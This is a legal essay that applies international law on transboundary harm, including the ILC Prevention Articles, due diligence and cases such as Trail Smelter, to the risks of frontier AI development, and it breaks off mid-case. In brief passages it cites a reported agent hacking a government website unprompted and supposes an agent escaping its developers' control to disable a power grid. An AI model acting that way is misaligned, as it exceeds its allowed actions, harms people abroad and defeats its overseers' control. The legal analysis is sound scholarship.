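# Balancing a State's Right to Develop AI Against Other States' Exposure to Risk

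## What does international law ask of a state whose activities endanger other states?

International law leaves each state free to pursue useful technology on its own territory but obliges it to prevent significant harm to other states. For most activities these rules don't conflict, but they can when the host state gets most of the benefit and other states bear some of the risk, as with a chemical works upstream of a neighbour or a nuclear reactor near a border.

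Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same conflict over longer distances. The United States hosts several of the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those still in training or testing. It can expect growth, tax revenue and military advantage from them. Australia has no say in whether a company in California starts a training run, but Australians bear some of the danger if the resulting system malfunctions or somebody misuses it. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) cites reports of a small-scale example, in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. The larger fear is catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or comparable irreversible loss across many states, up to human extinction. International lawyers have worked out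 how much danger a state may create for others, and whether its own gains count, mostly by considering rivers, smelters and power plants.

### The right and the duty

Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's 1992 conference on environment and development, states both rules in one sentence. States may exploit their own resources under their own environmental and developmental policies, and they must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Nearly all the wording comes from Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration. The Rio negotiators added "developmental", which makes the economic side of the right explicit. Neither declaration is about technology as such, so applying the sentence to AI is an inference from its structure.

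The duty in the second half of the sentence is older than either declaration. Lawyers call it the no-harm rule, and it requires a state to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to other states. The rule is part of customary law, which arises from states' general practice and their acceptance of that practice as law, and which binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty. In the *Trail Smelter* award of 1941, about fumes from a Canadian smelter that drifted into the state of Washington, the arbitrators held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. Eight years later, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, stated a more general rule in *Corfu Channel*, a dispute over mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It said that no state may knowingly allow its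 territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. *Corfu Channel* may be the more useful precedent for AI because it did not involve pollution.

### What due diligence means

The no-harm rule holds states to a standard of conduct called due diligence. A state must make appropriate efforts, in proportion to the risk, to prevent harm to other states, but it does not have to guarantee that harm will never occur. The commentary to *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) describes the standard in detail. These draft articles (the "Prevention Articles") come from the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. The commentary's benchmark is the care "expected of a good Government", one that has a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities.

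The commentary gives two examples of what due diligence requires. In the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, over Confederate warships built in British ports, Britain proposed measuring diligence by the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal thought this too narrow, because it overlooked a government's duty to amend insufficient laws. By the same reasoning, a government with no legal power to inspect an AI developer could not use its own weak laws as a defence. After the private chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had fallen short of due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

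The required level of care depends on the hazard. For an ultra-hazardous activity, one that rarely causes harm but causes grave harm when it does, the International Law Commission expects a much higher standard of care in designing policy and much more vigorous enforcement. It expects more of rich states with developed institutions than of poor ones, although poverty does not fully excuse any state. The standard also changes over time. A procedure that was reasonable ten years ago may not be reasonable today, so a state has to keep up with technological and scientific developments. In a dispute over compliance, the state that hosts the activity bears the heavier burden of proof.

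The International Court of Justice restated the standard in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on both the probability and the severity of the harm, and that as either rises, more is required of the state. States must consider the possible long-term effects of present activities. A state that disregards plausible signs of danger fails in its diligence even if the science is unsettled. Jutta Brunnée, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), stresses that because the duty arises from the risk, a state can breach it before any harm occurs, and another state needs proof of harm only if it wants compensation. An advisory opinion does not bind states in the way a judgment binds the parties to a case, and this one concerned the environment, but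 little in its reasoning about probability and severity is specific to greenhouse gases.

### The Prevention Articles

Customary law imposes the duty but gives little guidance on how two governments should proceed when one wants an activity and the other fears it. The Prevention Articles set out a procedure. Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur (the member who drafts and reports on a topic) when they were completed, recounts the history that shaped them in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). Work began in 1978 under Robert Quentin-Baxter, who wanted regimes to regulate dangerous but lawful activities without prohibiting them. He read Stockholm's Principle 21 as a balance between the freedom to act and the duty not to injure, and conceded that there was "no simple formula" for striking it. The one constant he found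 in state practice was that a state where a danger arises owes other states a duty to contain it, if possible on terms agreed with them.

Under Article 1, the articles cover activities that international law does not prohibit but that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm "through their physical consequences". The activities must take place, or be planned, in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control. The state where the activity takes place is the state of origin. A state that faces the risk is the "State likely to be affected", or affected state.

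Article 2 defines the risk as a range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm. The range excludes a very low probability of harm that would be only significant. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and its effect on health, property, industry or the environment must be real and measurable. Like the Court, the International Law Commission considers probability and magnitude together, but it gives no formula for combining them.

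Its commentary adds that risk is judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen, so an activity can fall within the articles even if its operator sincerely underestimated the danger. An activity can also come within them later. The commentary gives the example of a perfectly safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and new scientific knowledge about a hidden weakness can have the same effect. An AI counterpart could be a line of models that seemed harmless until tests uncovered a dangerous capability.

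Under Article 3, the core duty of the state of origin is to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm. Where it cannot fully prevent the harm, it must at least minimise the risk, and the International Law Commission understands this as reducing the risk to the lowest point. The duty includes identifying which activities are dangerous. Where private companies run the activity, the state must set up and apply a regulatory framework, but it need not involve itself in operations. Under Article 6, the activity needs the state's prior authorisation, and Article 7 requires the state to base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

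Affected states gain a right to take part in designing the system of risk management, but not a veto. Article 3 does not mention the benefits of the activity. Articles 9 and 10 take them into account: the states concerned consult on preventive measures and seek an equitable balance of interests, guided by a list of factors. The Commission meant Article 3 to work together with those two provisions. Prevention comes first, but the articles are less strict than the core duty in Article 3 suggests on its own.

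The Prevention Articles do not bind states as a treaty. Their drafters wrote them in the form of a convention, with a preamble that opens "The States Parties", but no convention followed. Pemmaraju records that when the Commission finished the articles, the UN General Assembly only took note of them. The Assembly's latest resolution on them, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), was adopted without a vote. It commends the articles once again to governments "without prejudice to any future action" and invites comments on whether to turn them into a convention. The Assembly had passed a resolution on the articles every three years from 2010 to 2022, but it deferred the item to its 82nd session, in 2027, rather than taking it up in 2025. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page for the 2025 session accordingly lists no resolution on them.

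Parts of the Prevention Articles nevertheless restate customary law. Custom already requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm across borders, and to assess the environmental impact of proposed activities that may cause such harm. In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted the commentary to Article 3 to support the view that well-resourced states owe more care. A government that ignores the Prevention Articles is therefore still bound by the customary obligations they restate. The provisions that go beyond custom offer guidance and a basis for negotiation.

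### Does AI development fall within Article 1?

Whether Article 1 covers frontier AI is disputed, and the Commission did not have AI in mind. Developing frontier AI easily meets most of the article's conditions. No general rule of international law prohibits it. The companies and data centres are on some state's territory, which the Commission treats as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. People disagree about how large the risk is, but a low probability of disaster is enough to meet the risk condition.

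The phrase "through their physical consequences" makes it difficult to apply the articles to AI. The International Law Commission used it to exclude harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, so the articles do not cover foreign workers who lose their jobs to an AI system. The Commission also required that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm follow from that quality "in response to a natural law", without an intervening policy decision. A sceptic can therefore make a good case that the articles do not cover AI, because an AI system produces information, and many of the ways it could lead to deaths abroad depend on somebody's choice, as when a terrorist asks for help with a pathogen or a government connects the system to its weapons.

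The Commission's own illustration gives some support to the case for covering AI. It explained that stockpiling weapons does not have belligerent use as its consequence, since someone has to decide to fire them, but that the stockpile may still be a covered activity because the material could explode by accident. An AI agent that escapes its developers' control and disables a foreign power grid looks more like the explosion than the attack, because no government or user chose the result. Criminal misuse is harder to place, because the criminal does make a decision, though hardly a "policy decision" in the sense of an act of government. A sceptic can reply that explosives are dangerous because of their chemistry, whereas software is dangerous because of what it does once somebody connects it to other machines. That reply has some force, but it seems weaker for systems that act through those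 machines without a person approving each step. The Commission also declined to annex a list of hazardous activities, partly because fast-evolving technology would soon have made it outdated, and this too supports coverage.

Even if Article 1 excludes AI, the no-harm rule in customary law may still cover it. The International Law Commission adopted the physical criterion to keep its topic "within a manageable scope", not because it found that custom has the same limit. Just Security, a law and policy forum, has published the view that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. On that view, the duty covers malfunction as well as misuse, and harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from human rights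 law, deriving a duty to address threats to life that AI development on a state's territory creates for people in other states. The case for applying any of these rules to AI seems arguable but not settled.

The rest of this discussion assumes that frontier AI falls within Article 1, because otherwise there is no balance under the articles to examine. If the reader rejects this assumption, the conclusions apply at most by analogy, as a guide to what due diligence might require under customary international law.

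### Why every state may be an affected state

In the classic cases, geography determines which state is affected, because wind carries the fumes and rivers carry the effluent. The commentary to the Prevention Articles similarly describes an affected state that knows which zones near the border are most vulnerable. But the definitions in Article 2 are broader. The states need not share a border, and an activity may have more than one affected state.

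With frontier AI, it is hard to name a state that falls outside the definition. Users can reach the same model from almost anywhere, an agent with internet access can act on computers in any country, and an engineered pathogen would spread across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into the AI supply chain because AI is deployed globally, data infrastructure spans borders, and countries have unequal capacities to develop and oversee AI. A government that cannot test a frontier system itself has to rely on the diligence of the state of origin.

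Climate change is the nearest precedent for danger on this scale. The International Court of Justice called it a "quintessentially universal risk to all States" and rejected the argument that the duty of prevention covers only direct harm from one country to another. The comparison is imperfect because every state emits greenhouse gases and is therefore both a source and a victim, while only a few states host frontier AI developers. The danger from AI is as widespread, but its origin is almost as easy to locate as a smelter. That should make it easier to identify which states owe the duty, but consultation would still be hard because a state of origin would face well over a hundred affected states, many with different fears and hopes for the technology.

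A state might not even need to show that it is affected. The Court held in the same opinion that duties to protect the climate, including the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, are owed to all states, so any state may invoke a breach. Brunnée infers that this must hold for every duty to prevent harm. The Court did not go that far, but the question may matter little for frontier AI, because few states would struggle to show they are exposed.

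## What does Article 10 tell states to weigh, and what happens if they disagree?

An affected state can oblige the state of origin to discuss a dangerous activity but cannot forbid it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the final text of the Prevention Articles, sets out how the talks begin, what the governments should weigh, and what each may do if the talks fail. Article 10 lists the factors to weigh and applies only within this procedure.

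### How the talks begin

Usually the state of origin starts the process. Suppose it plans to license a pesticide plant on a river, just upstream of a neighbour's drinking-water intake. It must assess the risk before authorising the plant. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm across the border, Article 8 requires the state to notify the neighbour and send the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for the neighbour's response before it decides.

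Under Article 9(1), any of the states concerned can ask for consultations, and the others must take part. They agree on a reasonable time frame at the outset and seek "acceptable solutions" on preventive measures. The International Law Commission understands such solutions as measures the parties accept, generally through some form of agreement. A government can ask for talks just to clear up an ambiguity in the notification. It can also ask after the plant has opened, because the duty of prevention lasts as long as the activity does.

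Both sides must consult in good faith. The Commission takes its test from the International Court of Justice's 1969 North Sea continental shelf judgment, which held that negotiations are not meaningful when a party insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. A state of origin that treats the talks as a formality would fail this test. A neighbour that refused to discuss anything except abandoning the plant would, it seems, fail it too.

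The talks concern preventive measures, and, as under Article 3, avoiding the risk comes before minimising it. Under Article 9(2), states are to seek solutions "based on an equitable balance of interests" in the light of Article 10. They may also consider factors that Article 10 does not list.

### Why affected states have no veto

If the talks produce no agreement, under Article 9(3) the state of origin may still authorise the activity. It must consider the affected state's interests when doing so, and the affected state keeps whatever legal rights it had.

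The International Law Commission tried to respect two considerations it regarded as equally important. The activities are lawful and normally matter to the economic development of the state of origin, which a veto by other states would disregard. But letting the activities go ahead without consultation and appropriate preventive measures would be unfair to other states, and consultation that was only a formality would not remove that unfairness.

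The Commission also worried about abuse. It recalled the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration between France and Spain, in which the tribunal observed that an affected state might paralyse genuine negotiations in bad faith. If the state of origin could act only by agreement, its neighbour could stop the plant by never agreeing. The risk grows with the number of affected states, since each would hold a veto.

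The drawback of this solution is that the state of origin judges its own case, at least at first. The Commission calls the state's remaining duty to consider its neighbour's interests "self-regulation". It reasons that a government that has heard its neighbour's concerns is better able to take them seriously. That may be true, but Article 9 gives nobody the power to check whether the government has taken them seriously.

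Because Article 9(3) preserves the affected state's rights, a state that relied on the Prevention Articles can still argue later that international law prohibits the activity altogether. It can also argue that the state of origin failed in its duty of prevention. Such a failure could make the state of origin responsible under international law, although the Commission adds that it would not imply that the activity is prohibited. For example, the pesticide plant could be lawful even if its government breached international law in how it regulated the plant.

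Earlier drafts warned states of origin that proceeded alone. Under the International Law Commission's *International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited* (1996), drafted by a working group that Julio Barboza chaired as special rapporteur, such a state acted "at its own risk". This phrase linked the state's decision to a separate chapter on compensation, which was based on the principle that victims should not bear the entire loss.

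Some members of the Commission wanted to delete the phrase because it implied that the state might be liable for any damage. Others thought that it only kept liability open for negotiation, and that deleting it would upset a fair balance between the two sides. The International Law Commission (1998) kept it in the text adopted on first reading, although the Commission had by then set aside the question of compensation. The final articles omit the phrase. An affected state can still seek compensation under any other rules that apply, but Article 9(3) no longer includes a warning that the state of origin may have to pay.

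### Suspension and fact-finding

Sometimes an affected state learns of an activity without being notified. Under Article 11, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may put it at risk of significant harm, it can ask the state of origin to notify it. It must document those grounds, because the International Law Commission wanted more than a vague apprehension. The state of origin then reviews its assessment. If it still sees no duty to notify, it must give documented reasons, and if these do not satisfy the affected state, the two must promptly consult as Article 9 sets out.

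The affected state's strongest tool during these consultations is Article 11(3), which requires the state of origin, on request, to arrange appropriate and feasible measures to minimise the risk and, "where appropriate", to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. The article does not specify who decides whether suspension is appropriate. The clause is part of the rules for cases where the state of origin has not notified the affected state, and Article 9 has no equivalent. A state of origin that notifies properly must wait up to six months for a response, but after that no article expressly requires it to keep waiting while consultations continue.

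Governments had disagreed on this point in their comments to the Commission. The United Nations' *International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited* (2000) collects comments from France, Lebanon, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United Kingdom on the first-reading text. The United Kingdom proposed that the state of origin should not authorise an activity until consultations had ended, and that the parties should agree on a time frame at the start. France wanted to delete the suspension clause, which then set a six-month period, because it thought the clause cast suspicion on a state that had merely failed to anticipate the consequences of its activities. If a period was needed, France preferred a reasonable one to a fixed one.

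The final articles include the time frame that the United Kingdom proposed, in almost the words it had quoted from the Espoo Convention on environmental impact assessment. They omit its proposed ban on authorisation during talks. They keep the suspension clause but replace the six months with "a reasonable period". The close match in wording suggests that the Commission was responding to these comments, though other governments may have made similar points.

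Article 19 covers disputes about the interpretation or application of the articles. The states first try to agree on a peaceful method, such as mediation, arbitration or a court. If they cannot agree within six months, any of them can require an impartial fact-finding commission. Each side nominates one member, and those members choose a chair who is not a national of any state in the dispute. If several affected states cannot agree on a common member, each nominates its own, and the state of origin may nominate the same number.

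A party cannot block the fact-finding commission by refusing to cooperate. If the members have not agreed on a chair after three months, any party can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one. If one party fails to nominate a member, the other can ask the Secretary-General to appoint a single person to serve as the commission. The commission can usually hear witnesses and visit sites. It reports findings and recommendations, which the states must consider in good faith but need not follow.

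The International Law Commission favoured this method because it thought disputes often arise from a poor grasp of the facts. That seems right for the pesticide plant, where a study of the storage tanks and the river's flow might settle most of the disagreement. Fact-finding helps less when two governments accept the same facts but value them differently.

Governments disagreed about Article 19 too. In comments to the United Nations, the Netherlands asked for a stronger body that could also propose terms of conciliation, and for a waiting period of three months. Turkey opposed any compulsory procedure. The Netherlands also noted that one member of the International Law Commission had wanted fact-finding to take priority over a unilateral decision to proceed. The final articles do not require fact-finding to come first. If the states take six months to choose a method and three more to appoint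 a chair, the pesticide plant could be running before any fact-finder inspects it.

### The six factors

Article 10 requires states to take into account "all relevant factors and circumstances" and names six. The list is open because the International Law Commission thought that no single list could suit every hazard. The Commission gave none of the factors priority or a fixed weight, since a factor that decides one case may hardly matter in another. It expected the list to allow states to "compare the costs and benefits which may be involved in a particular case". This is only a loose endorsement of cost-benefit comparison, because the Commission described the comparisons under the first factor as both quantitative and qualitative and offered no method for adding up the results.

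Under factor (a), states weigh the degree of risk against the means available to prevent the harm, reduce the risk or repair the damage. A high risk may be acceptable if good countermeasures exist. Suppose the pesticide plant has old tanks that will probably leak within ten years, but a containment basin would catch any leak. The neighbour then has a stronger case for demanding the basin than for opposing the plant. Harm that can be repaired should also weigh less, so a spill that kills fish the neighbour can restock should count for less than one that poisons its groundwater for a century.

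Factor (b) is the importance of the activity. States weigh its social, economic and technical advantages for the state of origin against the potential harm to the affected state. In support, the Commission quotes the *Donauversinkung* decision, in which a German court in 1927 compared one state's advantage with the injury to another. If the pesticide protects a region from malaria and the worst plausible spill would close the neighbour's water intake for a week, this factor favours the plant. If other factories already make the same product and a spill could leave a city without water for months, it favours the neighbour.

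Factor (b) covers only advantages to the state of origin, so if the neighbour's farmers also gain from cheaper pesticide, the governments would have to count that as another relevant circumstance. It also does not specify how far to discount a "potential harm" that is unlikely. The Commission's modern examples do not supply a rule because they are negotiated compromises, such as the agreements on French potassium emissions into the Rhine, pollution of the waters on the US–Mexican border, and acid rain.

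Factor (c) makes the same comparison as factor (a), but for the environment, and refers to restoration instead of repair. This looks redundant because Article 2 already counts environmental damage as harm, and the Netherlands had asked for the difference to be clarified. The final commentary justifies the separate factor mainly by the "particular importance" of protecting the environment. In the pesticide plant example, states would weigh the risk to a downstream wetland under factor (c) even if nobody farms it or drinks from it.

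The Commission also uses factor (c) to bring in precaution. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The neighbour could ask for an affordable filter without first proving that the pesticide kills the wetland's frogs. To illustrate the duty to keep up with science, the Commission cites the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros dams case, in which the International Court of Justice invited Hungary and Slovakia to "look afresh" at a power plant's environmental effects. However, Principle 15 covers only cost-effective measures and expects states to act according to their capabilities.

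Factor (d) is how far the state of origin and, "as appropriate", the affected state are prepared to contribute to the costs of prevention. The Commission starts from the polluter-pays principle, under which the operator or the state of origin bears these costs. But if the neighbour offers money, it may be reasonable to expect the state of origin to adopt more expensive but more effective measures. Suppose due diligence already requires one containment basin at the plant, and the neighbour offers half the price of a second. The offer strengthens the neighbour's request for the second basin, but Article 3 still requires the first, and the neighbour does not have to pay for it.

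This limit responds to an objection that the United Kingdom raised in its comments to the United Nations, that the first-reading version seemed to let the state of origin choose whether to comply with the duty of prevention "in full or at all". The United Kingdom wanted the factor to apply only when an affected state requests measures beyond that duty and is willing to help pay for them. France feared that affected states would have to pay because they were more developed.

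The final commentary largely addresses both concerns. The International Law Commission explains that the two states are not on an equal footing, and that an affected state contributes mostly to obtain protection "over and above what is essential for the State of origin to ensure". Article 10(d) itself does not contain this limit, so a government that reads only the article could miss it.

The operator's best argument comes from factor (e), which compares the economic viability of the activity with the costs of prevention. The Commission thinks prevention should not cost so much that the activity becomes unviable. If this were the only factor, a plant that barely makes a profit could refuse precautions that a richer competitor would have to take.

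The rest of factor (e) reduces that danger. Governments must also consider whether the operator could work elsewhere or by other means, or replace the activity with a different one. The Commission's examples are substituting a safer chemical and installing different equipment. If the pesticide company could build on the coast, or make an equally good product with a safer solvent, its thin profit margin at the riverside site would be a poor reason for the neighbour to accept the risk. The case is harder when the activity has no alternative and its operator cannot afford adequate precautions. The remark about viability then conflicts with the duty in Article 3 to take all appropriate measures, and the Commission does not explain which should prevail.

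Under factor (f), states consider the standards of prevention that the affected state applies to similar activities, along with those in regional or international practice. A neighbour that allows its own pesticide plants to use single-walled tanks will struggle to insist on double walls upstream, though the state of origin will find it hard to defend anything less if double walls are normal across the region. The Commission thought this comparison particularly useful where the states have no standard for the activity or want to improve the one they have.

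France warned that factors (c) and (f) together should not lower the threshold of prevention. This could happen if a poor state's weak domestic rules became an excuse for exposing it to danger from abroad. The commentary to Article 3 provides some protection, since it obliges the state of origin to adopt legislation that incorporates accepted international standards, whatever the neighbour's rules are.

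Article 10 gives both governments the same six factors to weigh but no fixed weights, so they can apply all six honestly and still disagree. The state of origin may emphasise the plant's jobs and thin margins, while its neighbour emphasises the wetland and the groundwater that nobody could clean. If they still cannot agree, under Article 9(3) the state of origin decides whether the plant opens based on its own weighing, and that decision stands unless a later legal challenge succeeds.

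### Where the list came from

The International Law Commission drew inspiration for Article 10 from Article 6 of the 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, which lists factors for deciding whether a state's use of a shared river is equitable and reasonable. These include the states' social and economic needs, the effects of the use on other states, and whether alternatives are available.

The two lists are similar but address different situations. States along a river each have a right to use some of the water, so a list of factors helps them divide a common resource. The pesticide plant's neighbour only wants to avoid harm, not to share a resource. The reason for weighing the plant's profits against that interest is less obvious than the reason for weighing one country's irrigation needs against another's.

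The International Law Commission's 1996 draft contained nearly the same list, but two differences affect who bears the cost of prevention. The 1996 factor on contributions mentioned only the affected states' readiness to pay, whereas Article 10(d) puts the state of origin first. The 1996 factor on viability referred to the costs of prevention "demanded by the States likely to be affected". Article 10(e) drops those words, so an operator can apparently cite any cost of prevention, not only the cost of meeting its neighbours' demands. That may make the factor more favourable to industry, though nothing in the final commentary suggests that the Commission intended this.

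The 1996 draft also contained a second list, for negotiating compensation after harm had occurred. Its factors included how much the state of origin benefits from the activity and how much the affected state shares in that benefit. A large benefit could therefore help the state of origin when governments chose the precautions, but could presumably increase the compensation it owed if those precautions failed. The Commission removed the second list along with the rest of the compensation chapter, so the final articles mention the benefits only where they can help the state of origin.

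The sceptical reading, that Article 1 does not cover AI, relies on phrases about natural law and intervening policy decisions from the International Law Commission's 1998 commentary. The final Yearbook commentary omits those phrases. The final commentary still requires a physical quality, so the omission does not bring AI within the articles, but it leaves sceptics with less text to cite.

Turkey was the most hostile of the five governments whose comments the United Nations published in 2000. It had voted against the Watercourses Convention, and it objected that the Commission was following a treaty only seven states had ratified. It described the draft as requiring the prior consent of all states concerned, although the draft already allowed the state of origin to proceed without agreement. It also argued that the procedure would discriminate against developing states, because they would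 have to go through authorisation, assessment, consultation and perhaps suspension for each new plant, while industrialised states would only have to manage their existing plants with due diligence.

Turkey also complained that the draft did not mention states' sovereignty over their natural resources. The final preamble does, and its next paragraph says that a state's freedom to carry on activities in its territory "is not unlimited", a point France had asked the Commission to include. The final Article 6 also extends the authorisation requirement to existing activities, which partly addresses Turkey's complaint about unequal treatment.

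The Netherlands wanted states to consider the economic interest of the state of origin when applying the factors. The first-reading text, like the final Article 2, mentioned disastrous harm only where its probability was low. The Netherlands also asked whether an activity with a high probability of disastrous harm fell outside the articles because it would presumably be unlawful already, and noted that the special rapporteur's first report seemed to imply this. The final commentary does not answer the question. If such an activity is already unlawful, governments would have nothing to balance, because the articles cover only activities that international law does not prohibit.

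The United Kingdom's objection was more fundamental. It regarded the duty of prevention in Article 3 as existing law, and warned that the provisions on consultation and balancing "may have the effect of undermining" it. It assumed that the purpose of consultation was to choose among ways of carrying out the duty, and asked the International Law Commission to make this clear in the text, but the Commission did not. In its final commentary, the Commission calls Articles 3, 9 and 10 a "harmonious ensemble" but does not show how they fit together.

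The British reading nevertheless has good support. Article 9(1) limits the consultations to measures that prevent harm or minimise its risk, and the commentary directs the parties to avoid the risk altogether if they can. The remark that an affected state's money does not reduce existing obligations also assumes that Article 3 requires something before any balancing starts. The best evidence against the British reading is Article 10's list of factors, because the importance of the activity and its economic viability would affect almost nothing if Article 3 had already fixed every measure that the state of origin must take.

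The most plausible reconciliation is that due diligence sets a minimum that weighing the factors cannot lower, and that costs and benefits help determine how much further the state of origin should go. On this view, the pesticide plant's neighbour can insist on the first containment basin however profitable the plant is, but the case for the second depends on all six factors. The Commission never states where the minimum lies, and a state of origin that wants to spend less on prevention has a reason to set it low.

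## How have courts and governments weighed one state's gain against another's loss?

Article 10 assigns no weights to its factors, so the best guide to how much a gain counts is how judges, arbitrators and governments have decided actual disputes. There are few such disputes. Most concern a river or a smelter, and several were decided on the wording of one treaty, which limits how far they support a general rule.

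### The sinking Danube

To support factor (b), the International Law Commission quotes *Donauversinkung* ("the sinking of the Danube"), a 1927 decision about water lost from the upper Danube. The river leaks through cracks in its bed near Immendingen and Möhringen, in the state of Baden, and most of the water resurfaces as the source of another river, the Aach. People along the Aach in Baden gained a good deal from this water, while people along the Danube downstream, in Württemberg and Prussia, lost water they could have used.

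Württemberg and Prussia sued Baden before the Staatsgerichtshof, the Weimar Republic's court for constitutional disputes. They alleged that Baden had made the leak worse to help the Aach. In 1874 Baden had refused to let a factory wall up the cracks behind its weir. Since about 1850 it had also required mill owners to get a police permit before plugging holes or cutting channels through gravel banks, and they never received one. Baden replied that it had merely left nature alone and that any extra loss was insignificant.

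The court's reasons, published as *Völkerrecht im Verhältnis deutscher Länder untereinander* (1929), start from a rule of international law that no state may substantially impair another's natural use of a shared watercourse. The judges said a court applying this rule must weigh the legitimate interests of both states equitably, considering both the absolute size of the damage and the ratio between one state's benefit and the other's injury.

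The court upheld the claim in part, but the ratio seems to have mattered less than a distinction between natural and human causes. The court put no figure on the gain or the loss in its published reasons. Its rule restrained only human interference, so Württemberg and Prussia had to accept the natural sinking, and Baden did not have to seal cracks that nature had made. Baden could not defend human interference by citing the rights of its citizens along the Aach. If those rights conflicted with its duties to its neighbours, they had to yield, and Baden had to settle the matter with its own people.

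The court also relied on the fact that both parties belonged to one federation. It expected a German state to give another German state's interests more weight than a foreign state's, though perhaps not quite as much as its own. Baden's finance minister had gone further in 1925, telling a parliamentary committee that a state in such a conflict should treat its neighbour's interests as its own. The decision therefore supports comparing gains with losses, but offers little guidance on how much weight to give a foreign state's loss.

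### Trail Smelter

The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators spent more of their time on how the smelter could keep running than on the rule they are best known for, which is the one against serious injury by fumes. Trans-Lex's *Trail smelter case (United States, Canada)* (1952) reproduces both awards. The plant at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border, was one of the largest and best-equipped smelters on the continent. In 1930 it released 300 to 350 tons of sulphur a day. The fumes reached a thinly populated valley in Washington. In 1935 the districts that the arbitrators described had about 4,600 acres of cropland and 466 people living on farms.

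The two governments agreed on compensation for damage up to the start of 1932. A joint commission valued all of that damage at $350,000 in 1931, and Canada agreed to pay that sum in a 1935 convention. According to the summary of the commission's report published by the United Nations, the commission allowed compensation for property owned by the county, but not for lost taxes, lost trade or professionals' lost income.

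For the years from 1932 to October 1937, the United States claimed just over $2.1 million, including interest, for an area of more than 140,000 acres. The arbitrators awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of the claim. They compensated only damage to cleared and uncleared land, and rejected the claims for livestock, businesses and property in the town of Northport. They also rejected a claim for the violation of American sovereignty, which the United States had valued at what it spent investigating the fumes.

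The 1935 convention required the arbitrators to consider the governments' wish for a solution "just to all parties concerned". They took this as an instruction to let the smelter keep operating under restrictions that would prevent foreseeable damage, with compensation if damage occurred anyway. They thought both countries had an equal interest in a fair rule, because an American company might one day injure Canadian land. They also quoted with approval the view that neither industry nor farming should prosper by oppressing the other.

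The arbitrators held that, as long as conditions in the valley stayed the same, the smelter had to refrain from causing any damage for which American courts would compensate a private landowner. They did not weigh the smelter's earnings against the farmers' losses. The smelter's value influenced how it would prevent damage, but the arbitrators did not permit it to cause a set amount of damage.

They first ran a trial of nearly three years, from 1938 to 1940, in which scientists tracked the gas with balloons, aeroplanes and ground recorders. The final award in 1941 set hourly limits on sulphur that varied with the season, wind and air turbulence. In the growing season, if a recorder six miles from the smelter showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for 40 minutes and the wind was unfavourable, the operators had to cut emissions by four tons an hour, or stop them entirely if the air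 was too still. After 1942 either government could ask for changes, and if the other refused, a panel of scientists would decide.

Canada remained liable for any later damage even if the smelter obeyed every limit, although payment depended on the two governments agreeing how to handle claims. The United States had asked for a tougher rule, with a fixed payment whenever the gas exceeded certain concentrations. The arbitrators refused because this would "unduly and unnecessarily hamper" the smelter. The smelter's benefit did count against the United States here, but only in the choice between two ways of protecting the country. The trial period seems to have worked, since the arbitrators found no damage between October 1937 and October 1940.

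The arbitrators also discussed two older disputes that bear on Article 10. In *Missouri v. Illinois*, the US Supreme Court declined to stop Illinois from discharging sewage into a river, partly because Missouri did the same. Factor (f) covers this kind of comparison between states' standards. In the other dispute, which concerned risk rather than proven damage, the Swiss canton of Solothurn sued its neighbour Aargau over a shooting range that endangered Solothurn's territory. The Swiss Federal Court banned the shooting, then allowed it again after Aargau had planned improvements, although some danger would remain.

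The Swiss judges thought Solothurn had gone too far in demanding that all danger be removed. The land there was flat, and absolutely safe ranges existed only in mountain valleys. Federal law required communes to provide target practice. Aargau did not have to take more precautions near the border than at ranges in its interior. The court therefore let one canton expose people in another to a risk of being shot, because the activity was useful and had no perfectly safe alternative. But the risk was small, a stray bullet would hit one person or very few, and both cantons belonged to the federation that required the shooting.

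### Why Justice Holmes declined to weigh

The *Trail Smelter* arbitrators drew much of their law from *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Company* (1907), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the affected state's loss as an ordinary loss. Two companies smelted copper in Tennessee, close to the Georgia line, and Georgia alleged that their fumes were destroying forests, orchards and crops in five of its counties. An earlier suit had ended when the companies promised to stop roasting ore in open heaps. They built tall chimneys instead, but Georgia concluded that these only carried the gas further.

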